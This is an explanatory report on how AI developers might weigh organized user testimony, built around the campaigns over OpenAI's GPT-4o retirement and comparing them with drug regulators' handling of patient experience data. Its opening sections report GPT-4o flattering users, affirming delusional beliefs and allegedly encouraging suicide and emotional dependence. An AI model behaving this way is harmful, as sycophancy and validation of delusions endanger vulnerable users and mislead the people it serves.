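# How AI developers should weigh organized user testimony about the benefits and harms of their models

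## What is organized user testimony, and why did GPT-4o make it a problem for AI developers?

Organized user testimony consists of first-person accounts of a product's effects that a group gathers or coordinates to get a particular decision. Patients have long given such testimony to drug regulators. AI developers faced it on a large scale in 2025 and 2026, when two groups with opposite aims testified about GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT.

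Users who want the model back post under the hashtag #keep4o, and many credit GPT-4o with helping them through depression, disability or suicidal crises. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal (in a report that To Vima republished) that the model talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025. He also credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He said thousands of people were screaming, "I'm alive today because of this model."

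The other group consists of relatives, plaintiffs, lawyers and support groups who blame the model for delusions and deaths. In January 2026 a California judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. In a separate suit, a mother alleges that GPT-4o coached her son toward suicide. The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion and says most involve GPT-4o.

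Both groups are describing the model's emotional engagement, meaning its tendency to express warmth, affirm the user and build a bond. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) calls GPT-4o a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people. The Tech Justice Law Project's lawyers brought more than half of the 13 suits, and its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) describes flattery that won users' trust, lengthened their sessions and made them emotionally dependent. Both sides also cite a post that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on the day the company presented GPT-4o. It consisted of the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI voice. Campaigners take the post as proof that OpenAI invited the attachment it later called unhealthy, while the lawyers take it as proof that OpenAI deliberately designed the model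 to create dependence.

Disabled people and people with mental illness appear in both groups, so the groups do not divide neatly into robust users who benefit and fragile users who suffer. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a disabled man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking and behavior.

### GPT-4o from release to retirement

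OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). People inside the company credited the model with large increases in daily users. Problems with it became public in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI had to roll back an update that made it flatter users absurdly.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, without warning. Many users complained on Reddit. Some said the change had broken their work routines, but Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had "helped me through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life." Within days Altman promised to bring the model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Altman admitted that removing models so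 suddenly had been a mistake and said that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies. That same weekend the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Its reporters found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them.

OpenAI then restricted use of the restored model. On 2 September it announced a router, software that could send some sensitive conversations to a different model regardless of which one the user had picked. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-chat when the topic was sensitive or emotional. Users who had chosen GPT-4o for those conversations objected that OpenAI was replacing it without telling them.

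Altman got a flood of questions about GPT-4o during a livestream he held in late October. He described it as a model "that some users really love" and said it was also causing some users harm they did not want. He said paying adults would keep access, at least for now. Campaigners took this as a promise and later accused him of breaking it.

OpenAI (2026) gave notice on 29 January 2026, fifteen days before the retirement date of 13 February. It wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. It said it had restored the model in August because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its conversational warmth. The company said it had since added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models and wanted to concentrate on the models most people use, but it did not mention harm.

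People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had given a further reason in internal meetings. The officials said they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harmful outcomes hard to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. The sources are unnamed, though their account fits Altman's October remarks. If their account is right, OpenAI's public explanation left out the consideration that mattered most to both groups. The campaign spent its effort disputing a usage figure. The Tech Justice Law Project called the retirement a victory for the families who had spoken out, and in the same statement attributed it to fear of liability ahead of a stock market listing.

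The campaign continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. On 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes and written messages about how the model had helped them. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that the main petition had 23,930 signatures on 11 October. It also described how the demands had shrunk. Supporters first asked OpenAI to return the model, then to stop substituting others for it, then to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organization asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete it. According to the outlet, OpenAI had not responded.

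Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid API. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the two remaining dated versions of the main model in the API on 14 January 2027. The opposing testimony continued too. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that week. These newer cases concern ChatGPT more broadly.

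### What makes testimony organized

User testimony is organized when someone solicits accounts from users or gathers them to support a demand. Most of what companies hear from users is not organized. For example, a person who writes to OpenAI that a chatbot upset them has made a single complaint. It may be accurate and important, but nobody solicited it or combined it with others to support a demand.

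A product rating carries even less information about a user's life. It is a number of stars or a thumbs up or down, usually given within seconds, and it records whether someone liked an answer, which may differ from whether the answer did them good. Ratings of this sort shaped GPT-4o. According to people involved in its training, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the ones they preferred.

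In a survey of a representative sample, by contrast, researchers choose the participants. They draw them from all users by a stated method, so that indifferent and disappointed users are as likely to be included as devoted ones, and ask them all the same questions. Such a survey is one form of systematic study, meaning research whose participants, measures and comparisons follow a stated method.

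Organized user testimony consists of accounts gathered by a group with a goal. The #keep4o movement used one press release to present an archive of more than 1,070 testimonials and to demand the model's return, the publication of its weights and a signed apology. In the petition *Open Source GPT-4o*, campaigners asked supporters to file disability-law complaints with the US Department of Justice and gave them step-by-step instructions. The Tech Justice Law Project promised to keep telling its clients' stories in public and in court. Bereaved parents can describe their own loss first-hand, but they must rely on memory and any chat logs they have to reconstruct what the chatbot did to their child.

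None of this makes an account false. People who have suffered or recovered often need a group before anyone will listen, and OpenAI clearly learned something new in August 2025 about how people used its product. But organization changes how much evidence a given number of accounts provides. Fifty letters that follow one template may be closer to one observation than to the fifty that unconnected strangers would provide. Legal filings have the same weakness. The eight attorneys general filed separately but shared lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in their complaints.

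### From "I got better" to "it made me better"

In one testimonial in the campaign's archive, a caregiver who had lived with irritable bowel syndrome for five years writes that "after two weeks with 4o, symptoms disappeared completely." Even if every word is true, this shows only that the symptoms stopped while the caregiver was using the model. Whether they stopped because of the model depends on what would have happened in the same two weeks without it, and nobody observed that.

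The gap has ordinary explanations. Symptoms of this illness come and go, and people tend to try something new when they feel worst, so some improvement would follow no matter what they tried. A person who starts using a chatbot may also change their diet, sleep or job. Expecting relief can also relieve symptoms.

The same caution applies to testimony about harm. A man who becomes manic after weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot may have become manic because of it. He may instead have talked to it so much because an episode was already starting, or the conversations and the episode may have intensified each other. Chat logs can show that the model affirmed a false belief or discouraged someone from seeking help, but not how the same person would have fared with a less warm model or with none.

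A randomized controlled trial deals with this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. Researchers might give half of a thousand volunteers a warm chatbot and the other half a neutral one for a month. Random assignment spreads people who are sleeping badly, recovering or hopeful across both groups, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the chatbot. Trials also have limits. If a model improved the wellbeing of half its users and worsened that of the rest by the same amount, the average effect would be zero, and reporting only the average would hide both changes. Trials of ordinary size are also likely to miss rare, severe harms. If a model caused a severe crisis in one user out of 10,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of recording no such crisis, but 800,000 users would have about 80.

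Testimony can bring such rare cases to light, but it comes from a self-selected sample, meaning people who chose to take part and may differ from those who did not. Someone who tried GPT-4o for company, found it dull and left has no reason to write to an archive of gratitude or to a law firm. The campaign's survey of its own community has the same weakness. Testimony can also obscure the harm these chatbots may do, because a person with a delusion that the model encourages may sincerely praise it, and people who have died cannot give an account.

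Selection would matter less if anyone knew the denominator, which is the number of people using a product or the hours they spend on it. Without a denominator, a count of cases cannot be turned into a rate. The archive's 1,070 testimonials might come from most of the people who relied on the model or from a small fraction of them. Three hundred cases of delusion would be alarming among ten thousand users, but among several hundred million, investigators would first have to ask how many people would have developed delusions without the product.

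The significance of OpenAI's 0.1% figure depends on which users are counted. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and arrived at about 100,000 people. The Wall Street Journal thought it could mean hundreds of thousands. The campaign objected that the figure counted roughly 800 million people who did not pay and so could not select GPT-4o. The petition *Save GPT-4o* called the result forced migration rather than low demand. The objection is sound on this point. If, hypothetically, 40 million of 800 million users could choose the model, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Even subscribers had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat. A small share of use is a fair reason for a company to stop paying to run an old model, but it is weak evidence of how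 much the remaining users gained or lost from it.

### The developer's choice

When a model's warmth may help some vulnerable users and harm others, its developer has to decide whether to keep, change, restrict or withdraw it. OpenAI tried all four with GPT-4o in about six months. It kept the model for subscribers after users revolted in August, restricted it by routing emotional conversations elsewhere, gave its successors some of the warmth users missed, and finally withdrew it. Each step drew protest because it moved risk from one set of users to another. Keeping the model left in place whatever was harming people, routing interrupted the conversations some users valued most, and withdrawal took away support that people had come to rely on. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who uses the model, warned that withdrawal could itself lead to suicides.

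Some critics treat users' praise for GPT-4o as evidence against it. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model*, one argues that the passion of the campaign shows the model's danger, because the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That may be true of some supporters, but as a general rule it would discount all favorable testimony, including from users the model had really helped. To distinguish emotional reliance, meaning dependence that may damage a person's wellbeing, relationships or obligations, from ordinary benefit, developers need evidence about how users' lives go, including the lives of users who don't volunteer testimony.

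OpenAI already faces a smaller version of the same dispute. In the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), users are asking it to keep a voice feature that is due to be retired on 11 December 2026. They say they depend on the feature for work, education and accessibility.

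## How do drug regulators turn patients' experience into evidence?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on clinical trials to decide whether companies may sell new drugs. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires it to publish, with each approval, a short statement on the patient experience data it reviewed. The FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), have since been working out which questions patients can answer and how researchers should ask them.

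### The American rules

The Act, as Congress amended it in 2017, defines patient experience data very broadly. The data may come from "any persons", including patients, relatives, advocacy organizations, researchers and drug manufacturers, but must be intended to provide information about patients' experiences with a disease or condition. This information includes the physical and psychosocial effects of the disease or condition, the effects of a treatment or clinical study on patients' lives, and patients' preferences among treatments. FDA's *Assessment of the Use of Patient Experience Data in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) gives the full wording.

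Nothing in the definition concerns sampling or accuracy. If GPT-4o were a licensed treatment, the #keep4o archive of testimonials would probably qualify, and so would the Human Line Project's collection of cases. How much such accounts can prove is a separate matter, which FDA addresses in a four-part series of guidance on patient-focused drug development. The parts follow the order in which a company would do the work:

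1. Decide whom to ask, so that the answers are comprehensive and representative.
2. Find out what is important to those patients.
3. Choose, build or adapt a measure of it.
4. Turn the measure into an endpoint, the result by which a trial judges the drug.

FDA completed the first part of the series in June 2020. The fourth part came out in April 2023, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, but FDA was still finalizing the series in July 2026.

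When FDA staff review an application, they fill in a standard table that lists the types of patient data the company submitted, where the review discusses them and whether the reviewers considered data from elsewhere. In interviews for Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of the Use of Patient Experience Data in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2021), companies, patients and clinicians said they did not know how FDA used the data in its decisions. The consultancy recommended adding a "Use in Review" column, with options such as background, factor in the decision and not used, and another column for the reason when reviewers set data aside. Without this information, a patient group can learn that reviewers saw its survey but not whether the survey affected the decision.

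### From interviews to a questionnaire

Research with patients often starts with interviews or focus groups. Interviewers ask open questions about symptoms, daily life and treatment, and continue until further conversations raise no new themes, a point researchers call saturation. This can reveal, for example, that patients with a painful disease mind exhaustion more than pain, which a trial that measured only pain would miss. But a small number of interviews cannot show how common the exhaustion is or whether a drug relieves it.

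To measure exhaustion, researchers need a patient-reported outcome, a patient's report of their own health that no clinician has amended or interpreted. They usually collect it with a questionnaire. FDA's slides from a public workshop, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), set out the evidence a company should supply before FDA will trust the questionnaire's scores.

The company has to show that the questions cover all the important parts of what it wants to measure. It then tests the wording in cognitive interviews, in which patients explain how they understand each question and answer option. It must justify how it combines answers into a score and handles blanks. It also has to check whether age, education, language, faulty memory or tiredness distorts the answers.

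The scores need testing too. Patients whose condition is stable should get similar scores if they fill in the questionnaire twice. Groups known to differ in severity should score differently, and the scores should correlate with related measures as the researchers predicted.

The company must also establish how large a change matters to patients. One common method compares score changes with patients' answers to a simple separate question, such as whether they feel better than at the start. Suppose people who answer "a little better" have typically improved by 8 points out of 100. A very large trial might detect an average advantage of 2 points over placebo, but reviewers would have reason to doubt that many patients noticed it.

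EMA's *Reflection paper on patient experience data* (2025) describes a tradeoff in how far back a questionnaire should ask people to remember. People forget things over a long period, but a short one may miss rare events. EMA also expects researchers to validate a questionnaire in a different study from the one that uses it to confirm a drug's effect.

A good questionnaire provides evidence of a drug's effect when everyone in a randomized controlled trial fills it in, including people on placebo and people who were disappointed. On its own, it cannot show that a drug works. Regulators take such trial results seriously. Eastern Research Group found that for many conditions that consist mainly of symptoms, patients' reports or similar assessments serve as a trial's main endpoint.

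### Meetings with patients

FDA also hears from patients directly, through public meetings on particular diseases, which either FDA or patient groups organize, and through smaller listening sessions that either side can request. These are the closest official equivalent to organized user testimony, but FDA does not make them part of its review of any specific drug application. Confidentiality law generally prevents staff from even acknowledging that an application exists.

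Reviewers told the 2026 assessors that they use the meetings to understand what living with a disease is like and where current treatments fall short. Patients' comments can also lead a company to change a trial's design, for example by scheduling fewer visits or using less invasive tests.

EMA brings patients closer to decisions by giving their representatives full voting rights on its committees for rare-disease drugs, children's medicines, advanced therapies and drug safety. It also invites individual patients to advise on specific medicines, and its safety committee can hold public hearings. Minutes from EMA (2026) describe a planned reform that would also give patients votes on the main committee that evaluates medicines. Most of the new rules are expected to apply from 2028.

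EMA consults individual patients because one of them may point out something that other sources miss, such as how long a side effect persists, and so prompt a larger and more structured investigation. EMA can use a single account this way without treating it as an estimate of how often the problem occurs.

### How choices become an acceptable risk

A patient preference study measures how patients trade off benefits against risks. FDA's medical device center sponsored one on weight-loss devices, using an online survey. *Medical Device Decision Analysis* (Gonzalez, Johnson and Hauber, 2012) reports on nine face-to-face interviews that tested a draft of the survey. *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions* (González, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) describes the survey that 540 American adults completed. All of them reported a current or past body mass index of at least 30.

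In a discrete-choice experiment, respondents chose between hypothetical devices that differed in effectiveness, side effects, risk of death, surgery and diet restrictions. The researchers inferred from these choices what risk respondents would accept, rather than asking them directly.

A simplified version with two features shows how this works. Assume that a device's appeal depends on weight loss, as a percentage of body weight, and on deaths per 10,000 patients:

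appeal = (0.1 × weight loss) − (1 × deaths per 10,000)

The two weights, 0.1 and 1, are invented for illustration. Device A brings a 15% weight loss and kills one patient in 10,000, so its appeal is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Device B brings a 10% loss with no risk of death, so its appeal is 1.0. A standard choice model turns the gap of 0.5 into a prediction that about 38% of people will choose A:

share choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38

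Researchers work backward from the observed choices between many pairs of devices to estimate the weights that best account for those choices. González and colleagues used a model in which the weights could vary from person to person.

With the weights in hand, they can calculate the maximum acceptable risk, the point at which the risk exactly cancels the benefit:

maximum acceptable risk = (0.1 × weight loss) ÷ 1

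For a 10% weight loss, the highest acceptable risk of death is one in 10,000, or 0.01%. For a 5% loss, it would be half that. The same equation gives the smallest weight loss that would make a given risk acceptable.

The invented weights reproduce a result of the real study. RTI International, the research institute behind the survey, reported that a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of body weight and keep it off for five years to accept a 0.01% risk of death. A more cautious patient would want more. The full calculation also includes how long the weight loss lasts and the device's other drawbacks.

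González and colleagues tested whether respondents took the size of the risks into account and found that they did, but the answers were still about imaginary devices. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out that the usual calculation finds the acceptable level of one risk while holding all others fixed, though patients face all of a real treatment's risks together. A patient might accept either of two risks alone but refuse both together. The SMART method calculates which combinations patients would accept.

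FDA soon used the survey in its review of the Maestro, an implant that blocks signals in a nerve between the brain and the stomach. The device had missed the endpoints of its main trial. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device* reported that FDA approved it anyway, relying partly on the survey's finding that obese patients would accept greater risks in exchange for weight loss.

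The trial measured how much weight the device helped patients lose, which the survey could not do. After 12 months, according to *Effect of Vagal Nerve Blockade on Moderate Obesity*, patients with the working device had lost an estimated 10% of their body weight and patients with a sham device had lost 6%, so about 4 percentage points were due to the nerve blocking. *Two-Year Outcomes of Vagal Nerve Blocking (vBloc) for the Treatment of Obesity* covers 103 device patients who came for assessment at 24 months. They had lost an average of 8%, and 34% of them had lost at least 10%. By then there was no sham group for comparison, and some patients had left the trial.

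Anyone using the survey's benchmark therefore has to decide what counts as the benefit. A patient who would accept a small risk of death for a 10% loss might refuse that risk after learning that the device itself contributes only 4 points. Approval may still have been reasonable, since adults can value a modest chance of improvement. But regulators had to rely on the trial for the size of the benefit and on the survey for how much patients valued it.

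### What FDA's reviewers actually use

The Cures Act requires assessments of FDA's practice in 2021, 2026 and 2031. For the second, which FDA published in July 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton interviewed 101 FDA staff in 27 focus groups. It also searched the review documents for 800 submissions that FDA approved between February 2021 and December 2025, including all 315 entirely new drugs and biological products from that period.

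About 73% of the reviews of these new products mention patient experience data, up from 68% in the 2021 assessment. Only about 13% mention data from outside the company that applied for approval. The table breaks down the 230 new-product reviews that mention patient experience data.

| Type of data | Reviews citing it from the company | Reviews citing it from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-reported outcomes | 80% | not listed |
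| Clinician-reported outcomes | 38% | not listed |
| Interviews and other qualitative studies | 7% | 2% |
| Summaries of meetings with patients | 2% | 11% |
| Patient preference studies | 1% | not listed |

Patients' experience thus reaches reviewers mostly as scores that companies collect. Preference studies appear in only three of the 230 reviews, although staff said they found them valuable. Preference studies have had more influence on decisions about devices, though they were rare there too at first. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted five completed US decisions that had included preference information by the time it was published.

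The use of patient data depends on the disease. It appears in the reviews of 10 of 37 new products for infections and all nine psychiatric products. A laboratory test can show that an infection has gone, but researchers can hardly study depression without asking patients how they feel. Many of the claims for and against GPT-4o concern mental health, which is similarly hard to study without self-reports.

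FDA staff also described weaknesses in the data. Some companies submit large volumes of it without explaining its purpose, or ask FDA for advice on interview questions and then don't submit the interview guide. Staff warned that the data may overrepresent highly engaged patients and underrepresent children, older people, people with severe disease and people who have difficulty understanding health information. The warning comes from their experience, and the assessment does not measure the imbalance. But if self-selection is a concern even in data that companies collect specifically for regulators, it is likely to be worse in testimony that a campaign gathers from its own supporters.

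The assessment does not establish how much influence this data had. Booz Allen counted mentions of the data in reviews, but a review can mention a survey that had no effect. The sample included no rejected drugs. Because of limited resources, the firm interviewed only FDA staff, so it could not learn whether patients and companies still have trouble seeing how FDA uses their data.

### The European paper and the international draft

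EMA's paper defines patient experience data more narrowly than the American law does. The data must directly reflect the experience of a patient or carer, without input or interpretation by a health professional, another third party or an AI-based device. If a user had a chatbot rewrite a testimonial, it might therefore fall outside the European definition, though not the American one.

The two agencies otherwise agree on much. EMA accepts interviews, questionnaires, preference studies and reports of suspected side effects, and wants companies to consider patient data throughout a drug's development. It considers social media posts prone to systematic bias and poor data quality, but thinks they can help reveal misuse of a medicine or why patients stop taking it.

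EMA's draft reflection paper on patient experience data drew 112 responses during a consultation that ended in January 2026. *Emerging topics from PED reflection paper consultation* (Gonzalez-Quevedo, 2026) summarizes the main criticisms. One respondent called the ban on third-party interpretation unrealistic, because someone has to score questionnaires and model patients' preferences. The draft exempts technical validation and aggregation, which partly answers the objection. Others wanted minimum requirements instead of encouragement, and a clear explanation of when patient data would count in a decision. EMA planned to publish a final version in the second quarter of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

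A separate draft guideline covers only preference studies. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed it in November 2025. FDA published it for comment in February 2026 as *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*. ISPOR, a society for health economics research, expects the final version in 2027.

Under E22, researchers should state their question and analysis plan in advance and should normally recruit a sample that represents the patients who would use the drug. E22 lists members of advocacy groups and people recruited online as examples of participants who may differ from those patients. Researchers should pay particular attention to groups who might have different preferences and be less likely to take part.

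The draft also lists ways to catch unreliable answers. Researchers can include a question in which one option is plainly worse, record how quickly people finish, and look for duplicate entries or AI-generated participants. If they remove suspect answers, they should also report the results with those answers included. A campaign could use all these checks in a survey of its own members, but it would still have to recruit people outside the campaign.

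Under the draft E22 guideline, caregivers' preferences may inform a regulator but cannot replace patients' own. The draft does not discuss them further. *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that industry groups in both the US and Europe have asked for caregiver input. A similar issue arises with testimony about GPT-4o, where parents and partners often describe harm to someone who saw the chatbot very differently or who has died. Their accounts can be important evidence about what happened, but they do not show what risks that person would have chosen to take.

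### What patients can settle and what trials must

Under both systems, preference studies supplement trials of efficacy and safety but cannot replace them, as E22 states explicitly. For example, *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, a study of epilepsy drugs, used interviews to identify the outcomes that mattered most to patients and a discrete-choice experiment to measure how much each mattered, then combined those weights with results from a clinical trial.

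In an invented example, patients value freedom from seizures at +10 and memory problems at −6. In a trial, drug A stops seizures in 50% of patients and causes memory problems in 30%, so its expected value is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. Drug B stops seizures in 40% and causes memory problems in 5%, so its expected value is 4 − 0.3 = 3.7. Drug B is therefore better by the patients' own priorities. Reaching this conclusion requires both trial data on how often each drug produces these outcomes and patients' ratings of how much the outcomes matter to them.

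Patients are the best source on how much pain they are in, and trials depend on their reports as factual evidence. Patients are also authorities on the burden of their illness, their priorities and the risks they would accept. But a controlled comparison is needed to establish what the drug did.

For GPT-4o, this means a user can say with authority that the model made evenings less lonely, or that losing it was painful. The user may also be willing to risk some emotional reliance in exchange for companionship. Claims that the model ended someone's depression or caused psychosis still need comparative evidence.

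Respondents in the obesity survey weighed their own risk of death from a weight-loss device against their own benefit. But a developer that keeps an emotionally engaging chatbot model for all its users also exposes people to its risks who would not accept the trade. A useful preference study would therefore have to include users who stopped using the model or were harmed by it.

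## What has organized patient pressure done to drug decisions?

Patients also campaign for or against particular drugs by speaking at FDA hearings, signing petitions and lobbying Congress. Some of the best-known disputes in American drug regulation involved such campaigns, including those over AIDS drugs, a bowel medicine called alosetron, and several later treatments. These cases can show what pressure is able to change, but not how often it succeeds, because they are not a representative sample. Disputes become famous because something unusual happened, and campaigns that the FDA ignored leave little trace.

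### Advisory committees and their public hearings

When FDA wants outside advice on a drug, it convenes an advisory committee, made up mostly of doctors and researchers. By law one member represents consumers, and since 1991 FDA has also appointed patient representatives. At a typical meeting the company presents its evidence, FDA's reviewers present their own analysis, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses FDA's questions and votes on them, though FDA does not have to follow the vote.

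Under FDA's guidance (2013), the agency sets aside at least 60 minutes for the public session unless the speakers need less, and usually gives each person five to ten. If too many people apply, it can hold a lottery or require those with similar statements to combine them. The company whose drug is under review may not speak in this session, but patients whose travel it paid for may.

The speakers are a self-selected group who heard about the meeting, were well enough to attend and cared enough to go, so they may not represent all patients.

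### Who pays the speakers

FDA encourages public speakers at advisory committee meetings to disclose financial interests but lets them decline. Committee members may ask speakers about their testimony but may not question them further about their finances. FDA refused a request from the consumer group Public Citizen to allow such questions, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Policy On Financial Conflicts Of Public Speakers At Advisory Panels Unchanged*.

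Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad found that 31 of the 103 patients and advocates who spoke at cancer-drug hearings from 2009 to 2014 disclosed a financial tie, such as paid travel or funding for their organization. None of the speakers who opposed approval reported a tie to the drug's sponsor. These figures come from a systematic review by Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues (2019), *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*. In ecancer's *Uncovering the financial ties of advocates for cancer drug approval*, Prasad said companies were using the public microphone as "their second presentation."

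The same review summarizes a 2018 study in which Matthew McCoy's group examined 112 speaking appearances at hearings on anesthetics and painkillers. Speakers who disclosed a conflict of interest had about six times the odds of supporting approval. If 60% of the other speakers supported a drug, for example, six times the odds would mean 90% support among those who disclosed a conflict. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 29 times.

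When a drug company pays patients' travel costs, it can change which sincere accounts a committee hears. The money may not have changed anyone's opinion, since a company has good reason to pay for patients who already love its drug.

Advocacy groups depend on industry too. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined 104 of the largest US groups. At least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, according to KFF Health News' *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma*. Penn Medicine reported that 37 of the groups had an industry executive on their board and only 12 had published a policy on conflicts of interest.

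The largest groups are not typical. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* (2017) describes a random-sample survey that covered 289 groups with median revenue of nearly $300,000. About two-thirds took industry money, and 12% of those got more than half their funding that way. Only 8% of the leaders said they felt pressure to conform to donors' interests, though leaders may be reluctant to admit it.

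Committee members can have similar ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the funders included the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently. Not every tie favors the drug. In an earlier study that Khabsa and colleagues summarize, seven of the 61 appearances with a conflict involved the drug's own maker, and 28 involved a direct competitor.

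### What AIDS activists achieved

The strongest case for listening to organized patients comes from the AIDS epidemic. In 1987 the FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, after a trial in which 19 patients on placebo died, compared with one on the drug. Most people with AIDS still had few options, and trials often excluded them or barred participants from taking other medicines. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP brought more than a thousand demonstrators to the FDA's headquarters.

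*Towards a feminist philosophy of engagements in health-related research* describes the activists as some of the first "expert patients", who taught themselves medicine and ran research in their own communities. They argued that trials should admit a wider range of patients and let participants take the drugs they needed to stay alive. They won seats on the committees that planned government AIDS trials. The FDA also accepted a "parallel track", which gave experimental drugs to people who could not join the trials while those trials were still running.

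AIDS activism was a major reason the FDA created accelerated approval in 1992. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate, which is a laboratory or other measure reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

The best argument for such rules is still that patients can die because of delay. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites an analysis of how much risk of approving a useless drug regulators should accept. Trials conventionally limit the chance of a false positive to 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, the analysis puts the best threshold at about 24% to 28%, because patients with a fatal disease lose far more by missing a drug that works than by trying one that fails. The argument is much weaker for an illness that people survive, or for a drug that can kill them.

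Some activists came to want stronger evidence. In 1993 a large European trial called Concorde found that people without symptoms who took AZT lived no longer than those who waited to take it until they became ill. The next year the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, urged the FDA not to approve a new drug, saquinavir, before a larger trial. Other activists objected. The movement had been most useful in improving how researchers tested drugs, which did not require activists to know in advance which drugs worked.

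### Alosetron's withdrawal and return

Alosetron, which Glaxo Wellcome sold as Lotronex, is the closest precedent for a product that some users need and that harms others. The FDA approved it in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhea. Severe cases can make people afraid to leave home, though the syndrome is not fatal.

By November the FDA had reports of 49 cases of ischemic colitis, bowel damage caused by reduced blood flow, and 21 of severe constipation. Horton (2001), the editor of the Lancet, wrote in *Lotronex and the FDA* that five patients had died. Trial results made it hard to blame the colitis on the illness the drug was meant to treat. In Wolfe and Stolley's *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, the epidemiologist Paul Stolley counted 16 cases of colitis among trial patients on the drug and one among those on placebo.

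FDA offered to keep alosetron (Lotronex) available under restricted distribution, but the company preferred to withdraw it. Janet Woodcock, who headed FDA's drug center, explained this to the many patients who had written to complain (Woodcock, 2000, *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock*).

The protests continued, and Woodcock encouraged them. In February 2001 she told a supporter that people with the syndrome could help most by speaking out about how severe it was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Moving to Revive Deadly Drug* (2001), she was also discussing the drug's return with the company, now GlaxoSmithKline. Officials told the newspaper that they expected to let the advisory committee vote on the conditions for alosetron's return, but not on whether it should return. The company was also funding patient support groups. Horton accused FDA's drug center of becoming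 the servant of industry, while the company denied using a back channel.

#### What the patients could and could not know

At the hearing in April 2002, Diana Hoyt of Atlanta said that she had taken four anti-diarrheal pills and put on a diaper to speak for a few minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panel, Amid Patients' Pleas, Urges Clearing Lotronex for Sale* quoted her as saying, "A life without Lotronex is a miserable existence." Lawyers for injured patients argued against the drug's return. Thecla Romeo, who had sued the drug's maker, had told the newspaper a year earlier that she lost her colon after about three weeks on the drug.

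Both women could be right about what happened to them, but Hoyt's improvement was harder to attribute to the drug. Wolfe and Stolley cited a review of 27 trials of treatments for the syndrome, in which a median of 47% of patients improved on placebo and treatments typically added about 16 percentage points. On those figures, 63 of every 100 treated patients would improve, but about 47 of them would have improved on placebo. Roughly three-quarters of the people who credited their treatment would therefore be mistaken, and none of them could tell from their own experience.

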